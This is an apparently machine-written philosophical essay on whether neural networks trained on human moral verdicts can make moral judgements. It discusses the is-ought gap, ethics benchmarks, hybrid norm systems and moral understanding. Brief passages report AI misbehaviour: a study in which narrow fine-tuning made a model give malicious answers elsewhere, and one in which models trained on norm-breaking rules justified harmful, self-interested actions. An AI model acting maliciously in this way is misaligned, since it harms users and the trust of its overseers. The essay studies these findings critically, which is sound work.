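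Liu and colleagues conclude from the near-perfect training scores that the task's difficulty is not the main cause. But a network can memorise labels that follow no pattern, so such scores do not show that the labels are learnable. People could easily disagree about whether keeping quiet about weed is a matter of authority, honesty or health. If they do, no rule would predict some of the training labels, and accuracy on new cases will stop improving at some point however the network works.

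The researchers then trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to produce verdicts such as "you should". The models' answers overlapped more with people's when training also taught them to name the moral category first. On one collection, Mistral's score for shared words doubled from 0.23 to 0.46. To find out which training cases were behind a new verdict, Liu and colleagues gave each training case $t$ a score,

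$$S_t=\cos\big(h(x_t),h(x')\big)\;P(j_t\mid x_t)$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal activity for a description, $x'$ is the new case, and the cosine is close to 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction. The second factor is the probability the model gives to the training case's verdict. For at least 97 per cent of the new cases, the model gave higher probabilities to the verdicts of high-scoring training cases than to those of low-scoring ones.

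A model that ignored the cases altogether could achieve this result, so it isn't decisive. Suppose a model gives "it's wrong" a probability of 0.6 and "it's rude" 0.1 for every description, and all the cosines are equal. Training cases with the verdict "it's wrong" will then have the higher scores because of the second factor. The model will also give that verdict a higher probability for every new case, so it will always pass the test without using any similarity between cases.

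Results on film reviews also raise doubts about the method. Of the ten reviews with the highest scores for a new review, only about half shared its label, which is what chance would produce with two labels, even though the model classifies reviews well. If the method does not identify the helpful examples for film reviews, it may not identify them for moral cases either. Liu and colleagues have good evidence that networks have trouble extending some moral categories to new cases, but not that networks can use only superficial similarity.

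### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can also reach the same verdicts as people while citing other reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 cases from ETHICS, 100 from each part. Three people from a pool of five judged each case and gave their reasons, as did seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. These three models agreed with the majority of the annotators on 88 to 89 per cent of the cases, which is about as often as individual annotators agreed with each other (about 88 per cent).

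For the common-sense cases, people and models ticked one or more principles from a list of ten, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of ticks $A$ and $B$ by

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If a person ticks harm and promises, and a model ticks harm and respect, the overlap is one principle out of three, or 0.33. The table gives the average overlap, except in the last two rows, which give the rate of agreement because only one answer was possible. The middle column covers the three models named above, and the last column covers all seven.

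| | Between people | Between leading models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense cases: principles | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Duties and excuses: principles | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Duties and excuses: main reason | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Justice: main reason | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

People's reasons overlap slightly less with models' reasons than with each other's. Most of the low overlap reflects how varied people's own reasons are. The leading models resemble each other much more than people resemble each other.

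The models departed from people in a consistent direction, which is better evidence of a real difference. In one case, somebody who is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth says no, because they stole the car. Everyone rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators chose "irrelevant" as their main reason, while all the models chose "morally wrong". Across the cases about duties, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38 per cent, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. The models also cited promises much less often than people did.

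Some of this may come from the form, which allowed only one main reason. A person who thought the theft was both wrong and irrelevant to the toll had to pick one. Still, the two reasons lead to different predictions. Suppose the driver had said, "No, because I borrowed this car." This excuse is just as irrelevant but involves no theft. A system that had rejected the first excuse only because stealing is wrong might accept this one. Machidon and colleagues did not run this test, and they acknowledge that their study does not show that the models' stated reasons caused their verdicts. The annotators were also few and had similar Central European backgrounds.

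### Looking for wrongness inside a network

Researchers can examine a network's internal activity, instead of asking it for reasons, to find out what its verdicts depend on. In *Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases of what is right and wrong to do*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2022) looked for a moral direction in language models that had no special moral training. They recorded the models' activity for phrases about actions, such as greeting people or killing them, and calculated the direction in which these patterns varied most. Actions that people approve of tended to lie towards one end of this direction, and actions they condemn towards the other.

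A good match between an action's position along this direction and people's verdicts shows that the activity carries information about the verdicts. But the direction may represent unpleasantness rather than wrongness, since either would separate most of the same actions. Killing, for example, is both wrong and unpleasant to think about, and greeting people is neither. Telling the two apart requires actions that are unpleasant but right, such as amputating a gangrenous leg, or pleasant but wrong, such as flattering a rich aunt to get into her will.

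Whether the network uses the direction is a separate question. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports a more direct test. Training a language model to give bad advice on one narrow subject made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained model made them rarer. The feature therefore affects the model's answers, but it may represent a villainous type of character rather than the wrongness of any act.

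A direction might pass every such test: it scores amputation as right and flattery as wrong, and altering it always changes the network's verdicts. It could still represent "what the annotators condemn" instead of "wrong". Every label in the training set fits both, just as "dog" and "dog or wolf" both fitted a training set without wolves. The two differ only where the annotators are mistaken, and their verdicts don't show which cases those are. Someone would have to identify the mistakes some other way, and there is no agreed list of moral truths to check against.

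## Whether facts about judgements can support a norm

Suppose a network predicted perfectly which acts people would condemn, even in cases unlike any it was trained on. Would its verdict give anyone a reason not to do something? There is a well-known argument that it would not:

1. The training data record what people judged or chose.
2. No set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what ought to be done.
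3. A system whose standards come only from such data has only factual premises.
4. So its verdicts have no normative support of their own.

A verdict has normative support if there is good reason to accept it as a claim about right and wrong, not just as a report about people. The second premise is the is-ought gap.

### From "is" to "ought"

The gap goes back to a passage in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume remarks that writers on morality start with claims about what is or is not the case, concerning God or human affairs, and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought" or an "ought not". Readers hardly notice the change, but he thinks it matters enormously. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he says these writers should explain how they can deduce it from entirely different relations, which seems inconceivable to him. Hume asks for an explanation but doesn't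 prove that none exists, although philosophers usually cite the passage for the claim that an "ought" cannot be deduced from an "is".

As a claim about logic, the second premise needs a small repair. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that "few people tell the truth" entails "not all people are truth-tellers or deception is ethical". The inference is valid because a true statement stays true when someone adds "or" and anything else. The conclusion contains a moral claim, but the premise gives no reason to believe that claim. They therefore say that if a conclusion is normative ($N_c$) and the premises ground it ($G_c$), at least one premise must be normative ($N_p$):

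$$(N_c\wedge G_c)\rightarrow N_p$$

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applies the gap to machine learning. We cannot work out what we ought to do by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken. Learning from people's choices therefore cannot by itself make a machine ethical. Gabriel considers three methods that seem to avoid stating moral principles: imitating a moral expert, inferring values from the behaviour of large numbers of people, and running a simulated evolution that selects the most moral agents. Someone still has to decide who the expert is, whether the data should include the behaviour of sociopaths, and what makes one agent more moral than another.

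*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes a similar argument about records of choices. A person who prefers one answer to another may be acting on a deep commitment or a whim, trying to fit in, or misunderstanding the options, and the record looks the same in every case. Spizzirri concludes that no amount of further behavioural data can resolve the ambiguity. This is too strong, because researchers can often find out why someone chose an answer, for example by asking again in clearer words. But they cannot find out in this way whether the commitment behind the choice is a good one.

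The slip that Hume described is still common. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveys 92 papers on morality in language processing and lists eleven, including the work on Delphi, whose models judge new situations using only descriptive data or without any normative justification. The criticism is fair if the output is "this is wrong", but not if the output is only a poll result of the kind that Talat and colleagues described.

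### Verdicts as evidence

Entailment may be too much to ask. A wet pavement does not entail that it has rained, since a street cleaner may have passed, but it is a reason to think so. People's verdicts could support a moral belief in the same way if people are better than chance at telling right from wrong. Suppose that each annotator gives the correct verdict with probability $r$, independently of the others, and that before anyone votes the act is equally likely to be wrong or acceptable. If $n_w$ annotators call it wrong and $n_a$ call it acceptable, the odds that it is wrong are

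$$\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{n_w-n_a}$$

If $r$ is 0.7, a vote of eight to two that the act is unacceptable makes the odds about 161 to one that it is. If $r$ is 0.5, the vote provides no evidence either way, and if $r$ is 0.3, the odds are about 161 to one that the act is acceptable.

So the argument is invalid as it stands, because facts can support a conclusion without entailing it. But $r$ is the rate at which people's verdicts are morally correct, which a record of verdicts does not contain. The assumption that verdicts are independent can also be badly wrong. Kim and colleagues mention that a constitutional convention in Pennsylvania voted by 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote. If the delegates were independent and $r$ were 0.7, the odds would be about 600 billion to one in favour of that decision being right. But many of the delegates presumably shared the same prejudice, and a thousand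 more with that prejudice would have added no evidence that the decision was right.

One might try to raise $r$ by choosing better judges. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics, as sense perceptions are the data of science. Anderson and Anderson followed him when they built GenEth, a program that infers general principles from ethicists' verdicts. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object that to check whether experts' intuitions tend to be correct, we would first have to identify valid principles without the experts, and then we might as well use those principles instead. They add that experts often disagree, and that ethicists' intuitions do not differ much from other people's.

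The first objection would also count against eyesight, which nobody can check without relying on some sense. We trust our senses because they mostly agree with each other and because mistakes tend to have consequences, as when someone misjudges a stair and stumbles. Moral convictions can also be compared with each other, as Guarini's contrast cases showed, but a person who misjudges a duty may never face any consequences. Verdicts are therefore evidence, though weaker than perceptions.

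### How people learn, and what naturalists say

Children also learn right and wrong from examples and correction. If learning from other people's reactions left a network with only factual premises, it would apparently leave people with only factual premises too. Kim and colleagues accept that rewarding good behaviour works with children, but they distinguish teaching from justification. A child may learn that seven eights are 56 because a teacher rewards that answer, but the reward does not make the answer correct.

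This distinction is a problem for the third premise, because the way a system acquired its standards does not settle which premises it can use now. The text used to train a network includes sentences such as "cruelty is wrong", as well as reports that somebody thinks so. Spizzirri doubts that this helps. In Constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written normative principles, but Spizzirri argues that the model learns only which revisions count as compliant, not what the principles mean. However, children also have little more to go on than what adults say and how they react, and we do not conclude that they never learn what "unfair" means. The is-ought gap cannot settle whether a network has learned this, because that is a question about understanding. The third premise is most plausible for a classifier that only outputs labels, since it cannot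 use one moral claim as a reason for another.

What a network learns depends heavily on its data. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, calls this a matter of luck, because a system that learned a true moral belief from good data would just as easily have learned the opposite from bad data. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay on the day of its release in 2016, after people on Twitter had taught it to write abuse. *Follow the Norm* (2026) reported that training language models on norm-breaking rules can lead them to justify harmful actions in moral dilemmas, often for self-interested reasons. People's moral beliefs also depend on luck, since someone brought up among slaveholders would probably have approved of slavery. But a lucky upbringing does not make a person's true beliefs unjustified.

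Moral naturalists also question the gap, because they think moral facts are natural facts that we can discover by observation. Chemists discovered that "this glass contains H₂O" and "this glass contains water" describe the same fact, although the first sentence does not logically entail the second. Similarly, if wrongness were identical to some way of damaging people's lives, someone who observed that damage would be observing wrongness, even if no description of the damage logically entailed that it was wrong.

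Spizzirri answers all moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, natural or not. Spizzirri argues that realists disagree about what these facts are and cannot tell whether a data set tracks them or only the biases of the people in it. But Spizzirri concedes that if realism is true, the problem becomes one of estimation. This is a large concession, because networks are designed to estimate things from imperfect data.

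Even so, naturalism gives little support to networks trained on verdicts. On most versions, the relevant facts are about things like pain, health and trust, and an annotator's label is only indirect evidence of these. The labels would record moral facts directly only if being wrong were the same as being condemned by one's society. In that case, the Pennsylvania delegates could not have been mistaken as long as their society agreed with them.

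### Two rules that fit the same verdicts

If the task is estimation, one might hope that enough data would lead to the right answer. Two possible rules cover acts that save some people but lead to the deaths of others. Under rule 1, such an act is acceptable if it saves more people than die as a result. Rule 2 adds the condition that the act must not use anyone's body as the means of saving the others. The first three cases in the table are in the training set, and the fourth is new.

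| Case | Saved | Lost | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track | 5 | 1 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Diverting a flood from a village to a farm | 100 | 2 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Sending the only ambulance to one patient instead of three | 1 | 3 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a trolley | 5 | 1 | Acceptable | Wrong |

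For any labels $j_n$ on cases $s_n$, the relative probability of the two rules after training is

$$\frac{P(R_1\mid D)}{P(R_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}\prod_n\frac{P(j_n\mid s_n,R_1)}{P(j_n\mid s_n,R_2)}$$

Each case on which the rules agree multiplies the ratio by one, so a million more flood and ambulance cases would not change it. A network trained on these cases will still output an answer about the footbridge. It may follow rule 1 because that rule needs smaller weights, but the size of the weights has no bearing on whether pushing the man is right.

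Real classifiers learn rules that fail in this way. According to *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, classifiers trained on Moral Stories scored 99.8 per cent, but their accuracy fell to as low as 51 per cent on cases where changing only three to five words reversed the correct label. Whatever rule they learned agreed with the right one on almost all ordinary cases.

One remedy is to label the footbridge case too. In surveys, most people say they would divert the trolley but would not push the man, so the label for pushing him would be "wrong", and the network would move towards rule 2. This settles which rule better predicts people's verdicts. A utilitarian, who thinks we should always bring about the best outcome, could accept that and reply that people give this verdict because they are squeamish about pushing. The new label supports rule 2 as a moral principle only if the people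 who gave it were responding to a real moral difference, and collecting more labels from them would not show that they were.

### Benchmarks and moral disagreement

A benchmark is a set of test cases with a way of scoring the answers. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) argues that nobody can build one for ethics. Its main example is the Moral Machine, a website where people from many countries chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A car's software could score well by making the same choices as most visitors. That score would measure ethics only if there are moral facts and the visitors know them. Some philosophers deny that moral facts exist. Error theorists think all moral claims are false, and non-cognitivists think a sentence such as "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false.

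A network can learn to recognise unicorns, although there are none, which might suggest that a benchmark for ethics can do without moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that pictures of unicorns exist, and the labels are correct about the pictures. Moral labels could likewise be correct about social conventions, but the makers of ethics benchmarks seem to want labels that are correct about more than conventions.

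LaCroix and Luccioni leave open whether there are moral facts, and stress that even experts disagree about it. Disagreement alone is weak evidence that a question has no answer. Geologists argued for decades about whether continents move, and that question had an answer. Moral disagreement is more worrying because it can persist even when people agree on everything else. Two people may know exactly what would happen on the footbridge and still disagree about whether to push. But philosophers have disagreed just as persistently about whether moral facts exist. If lasting disagreement proved that a question had no answer, this question would have no answer either, and error theorists could not be right that there are no moral facts.

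A safer conclusion is that some moral questions are hard to answer. That is enough to make a benchmark of dilemmas unreliable, because its makers cannot show that their labels are correct. For easier cases, calling ethical benchmarking "impossible" seems too strong. A non-cognitivist can condemn torturing a child for fun and reject any system that recommends it. She would be testing the system against values she holds and is prepared to defend. This is close to LaCroix and Luccioni's recommendation to talk about values instead of ethics and to say whose values they are. They also argue that no benchmark can cover all the rare situations a system may meet. That is also true of driving tests, and it limits what a good score proves without making the test useless.

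### Adding a norm by hand

Verdicts cannot supply a norm by themselves, but a designer can add one. Kim and colleagues describe how other researchers turned answers from the Moral Machine into a voting system for cars. The reasoning is roughly that the option with the most points is right, that people gave the most points to saving the passenger, and that saving the passenger is therefore right. The argument is valid because its first premise is a bridging norm, which connects facts about votes to a conclusion about what to do.

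The votes do not determine which voting rule the car ought to follow. The researchers used the Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose three voters rank three options in the order A, B, C, and two voters rank them B, C, A. Option A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2. So B wins, although most voters put A first. Under a rule that counts only first choices, A would win with the same five rankings.

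Spizzirri argues that assuming a normative framework and using data to fill in its details "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it". Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, likewise say that the norm "machines ought to have our values" raises the same problem at a deeper level, because we can ask which facts justify it. They are right that facts about votes can't justify it, but no norm that people live by can be justified by facts alone. A doctor who gives morphine relies on the norm that one ought to relieve pain, and no measurement of the patient justifies that norm by itself. If the norm connecting the data to the system's verdicts is a good one, whatever supports it also supports the verdicts, even though the norm did not come from the data.

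The norm that machines ought to have our values is not a good one. Kim and colleagues note that most people cheat a little, and that people do not want to have all the values they observe in each other. Gabriel makes a better proposal, that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, not to discover the true moral theory. Such a norm makes facts about what people would accept relevant, but it still needs a defence against the objection that a fair procedure can endorse something terrible.

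### Joining principles to learned facts

Hybrid proposals write the norms down and leave the facts to learning. In the version by Kim and colleagues, learning does none of the normative work. A principle yields a proposition that must be true if an action is to be ethical, and the system then uses data to find out whether it is true. One of their principles concerns generalisation. If an agent $a$ has reasons $C$ for an action $A$, the agent must be able to believe rationally that everyone with those reasons could act on them while the reasons still held for $a$:

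$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C(x)\Rightarrow_x A(x)\big)\wedge C(a)\wedge A(a)\Big)$$

Here $\Diamond_a$ stands for "$a$ can rationally believe that", $P$ for "it is physically possible that", and the arrow for "treats as a justification for". Suppose I steal a watch from an open display because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole, shops would improve their security, and I could no longer get away with it. The condition is false, so the theft is unethical.

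The table splits this case and three others into their two parts. The first three cases come from Kim and colleagues, and the last from Olson.

| Act | What people stipulate | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a watch | The reasons must survive everyone's acting on them | Shops would respond to widespread theft |
| Using an ambulance siren on every trip | The same principle | Drivers would start to ignore sirens |
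| Pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap | Among permitted acts, choose the one with the greatest expected benefit | Whether local drivers expect this and make room |
| Hitting one's brother with a bat | Harming people is wrong | Being hit with a bat causes harm |

The traffic case shows how popular opinion can matter without becoming the standard. Where drivers consider it wrong to pull in without a gap, nobody expects it, so it is dangerous, and the opinion is evidence of that danger. However, the two columns are not always easy to separate. Olson admits that it takes a lot of experience to know what counts as harm. If moral terms are shapeless, and "harm" is partly a moral term, the system would be learning some moral content along with the facts.

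Kim and colleagues derive the generalisation principle from the idea that a reason which justifies an act for one person justifies it for anyone in the same position. They say that they do not try to defend their chosen principles in detail. A defence would have to deal with harmless plans that fail the test. Suppose I go to the cinema on Monday at noon because I like empty cinemas and it is empty then. If everyone who likes empty cinemas did the same, it would be full, so the principle seems to condemn my trip. A defender could describe my reasons differently, but we look for another description only because we are already sure that the trip is innocent. People therefore test principles partly by their verdicts on cases, even when the principles were supposed to make those verdicts unnecessary.

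Under Olson's proposal, a system can ground a norm it has learned from other people only by tracing it to a moral first principle or to another norm it has already grounded. It can trace "do not hit your brother with a bat" to the wrongness of harming people, but it cannot trace "wear a suit to meetings" to any such principle or norm, so wearing a suit remains a convention. If a troll on Twitter writes that people should hate some group, the system can record this as evidence of what the troll's society thinks without adopting the norm itself.

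Olson suggests testing systems by training them first on ordinary verdicts and then on reversed ones. A grounded system should change its verdicts about suits but not about bats. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) reports that a norm learner with built-in moral prohibitions still judged moral situations correctly after hostile training, and could still learn conventions. This protection is useful, but it shows that the axioms are stable, not that they are true, since a system with the axiom that foreigners do not matter would resist correction just as well.

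Olson raises the most serious objection to the proposal, which is that the first principles may rest only on the word of whoever encoded them. The system would then give the encoder a higher status than the people on Twitter. Olson replies that very abstract principles depend less on any particular society, but takes the objection seriously. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) also holds that moral norms need more than an empirical basis, and leaves open whether the further basis is reason, emotion or something else.

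The distinction between teaching and justification also applies to hybrid systems. The fact that someone typed in "harming people is wrong" explains why the axiom is in the system, but the axiom may be justified by reasons unrelated to that person. People have to supply those reasons, as they do for a network trained on verdicts. This is easier with a hybrid because its norms are written down where others can dispute them, whereas Delphi's norms depended partly on who happened to label the data.

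## Whether correct verdicts amount to moral judgement

Even if people have supplied good norms and a network gives the right verdict in every case tested, it could be right for a bad reason. Imagine two classifiers trained on newspaper reports, and assume for simplicity that an act in these reports is wrong exactly when it harms someone. The harm classifier responds to harm, while the word classifier responds to the word "victim", which appears in these reports only when an act harms someone, and always when it does. Both have given the correct verdict on 3,000 new reports from the same newspaper.

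| Sentence | Does the act harm someone? | Harm classifier | Word classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| He punched the victim. | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| He poured her some tea. | No | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| He poisoned her tea. | Yes | Wrong | Acceptable |
| He drove the victim to hospital. | No | Acceptable | Wrong |

The newspaper's reports are all like the first two rows, so the test could not tell the classifiers apart.

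A nurse might nearly always be able to tell when relatives are wrongly pressing a patient to refuse treatment, without being able to say how. She seems to be making moral judgements, and the word classifier does not. A good account of moral judgement should explain this difference and also address the harm classifier, which is a harder case.

### Moral understanding and testimony

The philosopher Alison Hills gave an influential account of moral understanding, the grasp of why an act is right or wrong, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), and restated it in *Moral Testimony* (2013). On her account, moral understanding involves six abilities, four of which involve explanations. Suppose someone understands that reading a friend's diary was wrong because it betrayed her trust. He can follow another person's explanation of this and give one in his own words. He can also conclude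 that the act was wrong when told about the betrayal, and supply the reason when told that the act was wrong. He can do these last two things in similar cases too, such as listening in on a private phone call.

Hills distinguishes this from trusting pure moral testimony, which means accepting a moral claim on someone's word without being given reasons. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but in Hills's view his action has no moral worth, because he doesn't respond to what makes it right. Hills describes a virtuous person as her own moral compass, and Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* contrasts this with merely having access to one. Someone with a perfectly reliable neural network on his phone would have such access.

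Of the abilities that make up understanding on Hills's account, the harm classifier has at most the two that involve drawing conclusions. The word classifier lacks even those, because it bases its conclusions on the wrong thing. But the nurse cannot explain her verdicts either, so on this account her understanding is at best partial.

Some philosophers think this asks too much. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa holds that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills's account cannot explain why first-hand experience matters. For example, someone who has been humiliated in public may better understand why humiliating people is wrong, even if she explains it in the same words as before. Dishaw's *The Object of Moral Understanding* (2024) discusses the view that people can understand why something is so without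 being able to put it into words.

Moral psychology also suggests that the nurse can judge without being able to give her reasons. In *Dubito Ergo Sum*, Dörfler and Cuthbert report broad agreement among moral psychologists that people reach moral judgements mainly by intuition, and turn to ethical theories when they need to justify them. Dörfler and Cuthbert think that people also sometimes reason their way to a verdict. If judging required having reasons ready to give, many everyday judgements would not count. So the word classifier's failure to give reasons cannot be what disqualifies it. A better explanation is that its verdicts depend on a word that has nothing to do with right and wrong, whereas the nurse's presumably depend on signs of pressure. The harm classifier's verdicts do depend on the right thing, but four arguments imply that it is not judging either.

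### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object to weapons that would choose their own targets. One of their arguments applies even to a weapon that never chose a wrong one:

1. Anyone who decides whether to kill in war ought to act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, or an attitude of taking something to be a reason.
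3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
4. So they cannot kill for the right reasons, which counts against using them.

They support the first premise with the case of a racist soldier who enlists because he wants to kill people of a certain race, but who attacks only legitimate targets. Most of us would object to sending him, although he does exactly what a good soldier would do.

Purves and Jenkins later raised a problem for their own argument. With Skerker, they point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, we should welcome replacing them with such machines. Young goes further in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), arguing that, as far as reasons are concerned, such a machine is preferable to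 ordinary troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons.

The 2015 paper partly answers this with the example of a sociopathic soldier, who recognises no moral reasons but need not have a hateful motive. Many people would still object to an army of sociopaths, but this might be because they expect sociopaths to commit atrocities, and that expectation is hard to set aside when considering the example.

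Accuracy also matters. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) compares a soldier of sound moral judgement who selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a machine that does so 5 per cent of the time. Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough difference in accuracy could outweigh their objection. They also accept the awkward consequence that landmines able to recognise civilians would face an objection that ordinary landmines do not, because only those that recognise civilians would select whom to kill.

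These replies are good reasons to prefer the machine in some circumstances, but they do not show that it judges, and they do not address the second premise. A smoke alarm responds to smoke, and smoke is a good reason to wake people, but the alarm does not wake people for that reason. The harm classifier may respond to harm in the same way. If acting for a reason requires consciousness, testing the classifier's verdicts could not show that it acts for reasons.

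### Advice and the life behind it

A different argument concerns who gives the moral advice. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably survive, but with a reduced quality of life. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, which reproduces the advice of a panel of experts with extremely high accuracy. He follows the advice and sleeps well that night.

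Sparrow thinks Adam has been foolish, whereas there is nothing foolish about using an app to work out the interest on a mortgage. His explanation, which draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it, and nobody else can take over the responsibility or the remorse.
2. The authority of moral advice depends partly on the life and character of the person who gives it.
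3. Machines have no lives of the relevant kind, and we cannot make sense of their feeling remorse.
4. So machines can neither give advice with moral authority nor face moral decisions of their own.

The first premise is convincing, but it would apply equally if Adam had asked a wise friend. It shows that Adam must decide for himself, not that the advice was bad. The second premise confuses evidence that an adviser is knowledgeable with what makes the advice true. If a woman who has sat with her own dying father tells Adam what she regrets, her experience gives him evidence that she knows what she is talking about, but it does not make what she says true. Sparrow himself holds that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that nobody can make a decision right by approving of it.

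Some advice is valuable whoever gives it. Adam's father, Zack, was a utilitarian who argued that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but he often put his own family first. An anonymous letter pointing out that Adam is about to treat his father's theories as his father's wishes could change how Adam sees the decision, even if a machine wrote it. Sparrow allows that machines, like books, can offer new ways of framing a dilemma, though he thinks such advice often leaves people unmoved.

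Sparrow's point about remorse is harder to answer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so engineers should build them to interpret human blame and respond to it. A robot could usefully respond by changing its behaviour, but a person who feels remorse does more than avoid repeating the act. She may be unable to forgive herself for something that could never happen again, and there is no obvious counterpart to that in changing a robot's weights. Sparrow adds that a machine would need an expressive face and body before we could tell real remorse from a pretence. That seems too strict, since a paralysed person who can only type can still convince us that she is sorry.

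### Practical wisdom and regularities

Purves and colleagues also argue that moral judgement cannot be codified, meaning reduced to a complete list of principles, and that a programmed machine would need such a list. Philosophical Disquisitions answers that a machine can learn from sample cases without anyone writing the principles down. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, offer a version of the argument meant to apply to machines that learn.

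They start from Aristotle's distinction between natural virtue and full virtue. A person with natural virtue has good habits and wants to do the right thing. Full virtue also requires *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation, including when to break a rule. Groff and Symons are willing to suppose that machine learning could achieve what they call "nice teenager level morality". They deny that it could go further:

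1. Full moral virtue requires practical wisdom.
2. Practical wisdom does not consist in following rules or regularities of any kind.
3. A trained system can act only on regularities in its training examples or on rules.
4. So a trained system cannot have full moral virtue.

In one of Groff and Symons's examples, you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day while he is away, but your favourite band, which you have wanted to see all your life, is playing in another town. They think at least some of us would forgive you for going. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise. A machine trained to respect both promises and personal goals would need some way to decide which matters more here. Groff and Symons ask whether, if it learned that from another set of examples, it might then need yet another way to rank what it had learned.

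A network trained on overall verdicts about cases like the geraniums could avoid this regress by learning how the considerations combine, as in the example of pleasure and cruelty, without a further rule for ranking them. If every ranking required another, wise people would face the regress too.

The second premise is the most doubtful. Groff and Symons say that the only rule covering every case is to do what the wise person would do. But as with breeds of dog, there may be a regularity that a network can learn even though nobody can state it. To rule this out, one must claim that wise judgement involves no regularity at all, not even in how a wise person's brain responds to a situation. Groff and Symons accept this consequence, because they hold that practical wisdom is a power that no description in terms of regular sequences can capture. They say their argument commits its supporters to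 a metaphysics that allows for such powers, and they concede that little of their argument will persuade a Kantian or a utilitarian.

The harm classifier has a real weakness, even for someone who rejects the metaphysics. Harm is its only consideration, so it can never weigh harm against anything else. It would classify breaking a patient's rib during resuscitation as wrong. The nurse comes much closer to Aristotle's ideal, and on his account her inability to state a rule counts in her favour.

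### Reckoning without care

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith calls what computers do "reckoning" and contrasts it with judgement. According to the University of Toronto's announcement of the book, he means by judgement a dispassionate, deliberative kind of thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains why he thinks learning systems still only reckon. In a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland, they don't "give a damn". The argument can be put like this:

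1. To judge something, one must care whether one has got it right.
2. A system can care about this only if the result means something to it.
3. The results of a network's calculations mean nothing to it.
4. So the network does not judge.

The review also says that such systems have no "skin in the game", which suggests that a judge must stand to gain or lose. That can't be a requirement, because courts remove judges who have a personal stake in a case. We want a judge to care about the truth and about the people in front of her, which fits better with Smith's word "dispassionate". She shows this care by asking for another witness when there isn't enough evidence, or by admitting that an earlier ruling was wrong.

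Engineers could build some of that behaviour, such as a network that declines to answer when a photograph is blurred or asks for more information. Dörfler and Cuthbert argue that morality requires the ability to doubt oneself, and that AI lacks it. When a network is trained on divided verdicts, the probabilities it outputs only predict how the annotators would split. They may look like doubt, but the prediction can be quite certain. The network could doubt the annotators only if it had some standard besides their labels.

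If a future system questioned its own standards, looked for evidence against them and changed its behaviour as a result, the third premise would be much less obvious. A critic could still insist that nothing mattered to the system. That disagreement would be about consciousness, as it was with acting for reasons, and further verdicts from the system would not resolve it.

### Reliability when everyone agrees

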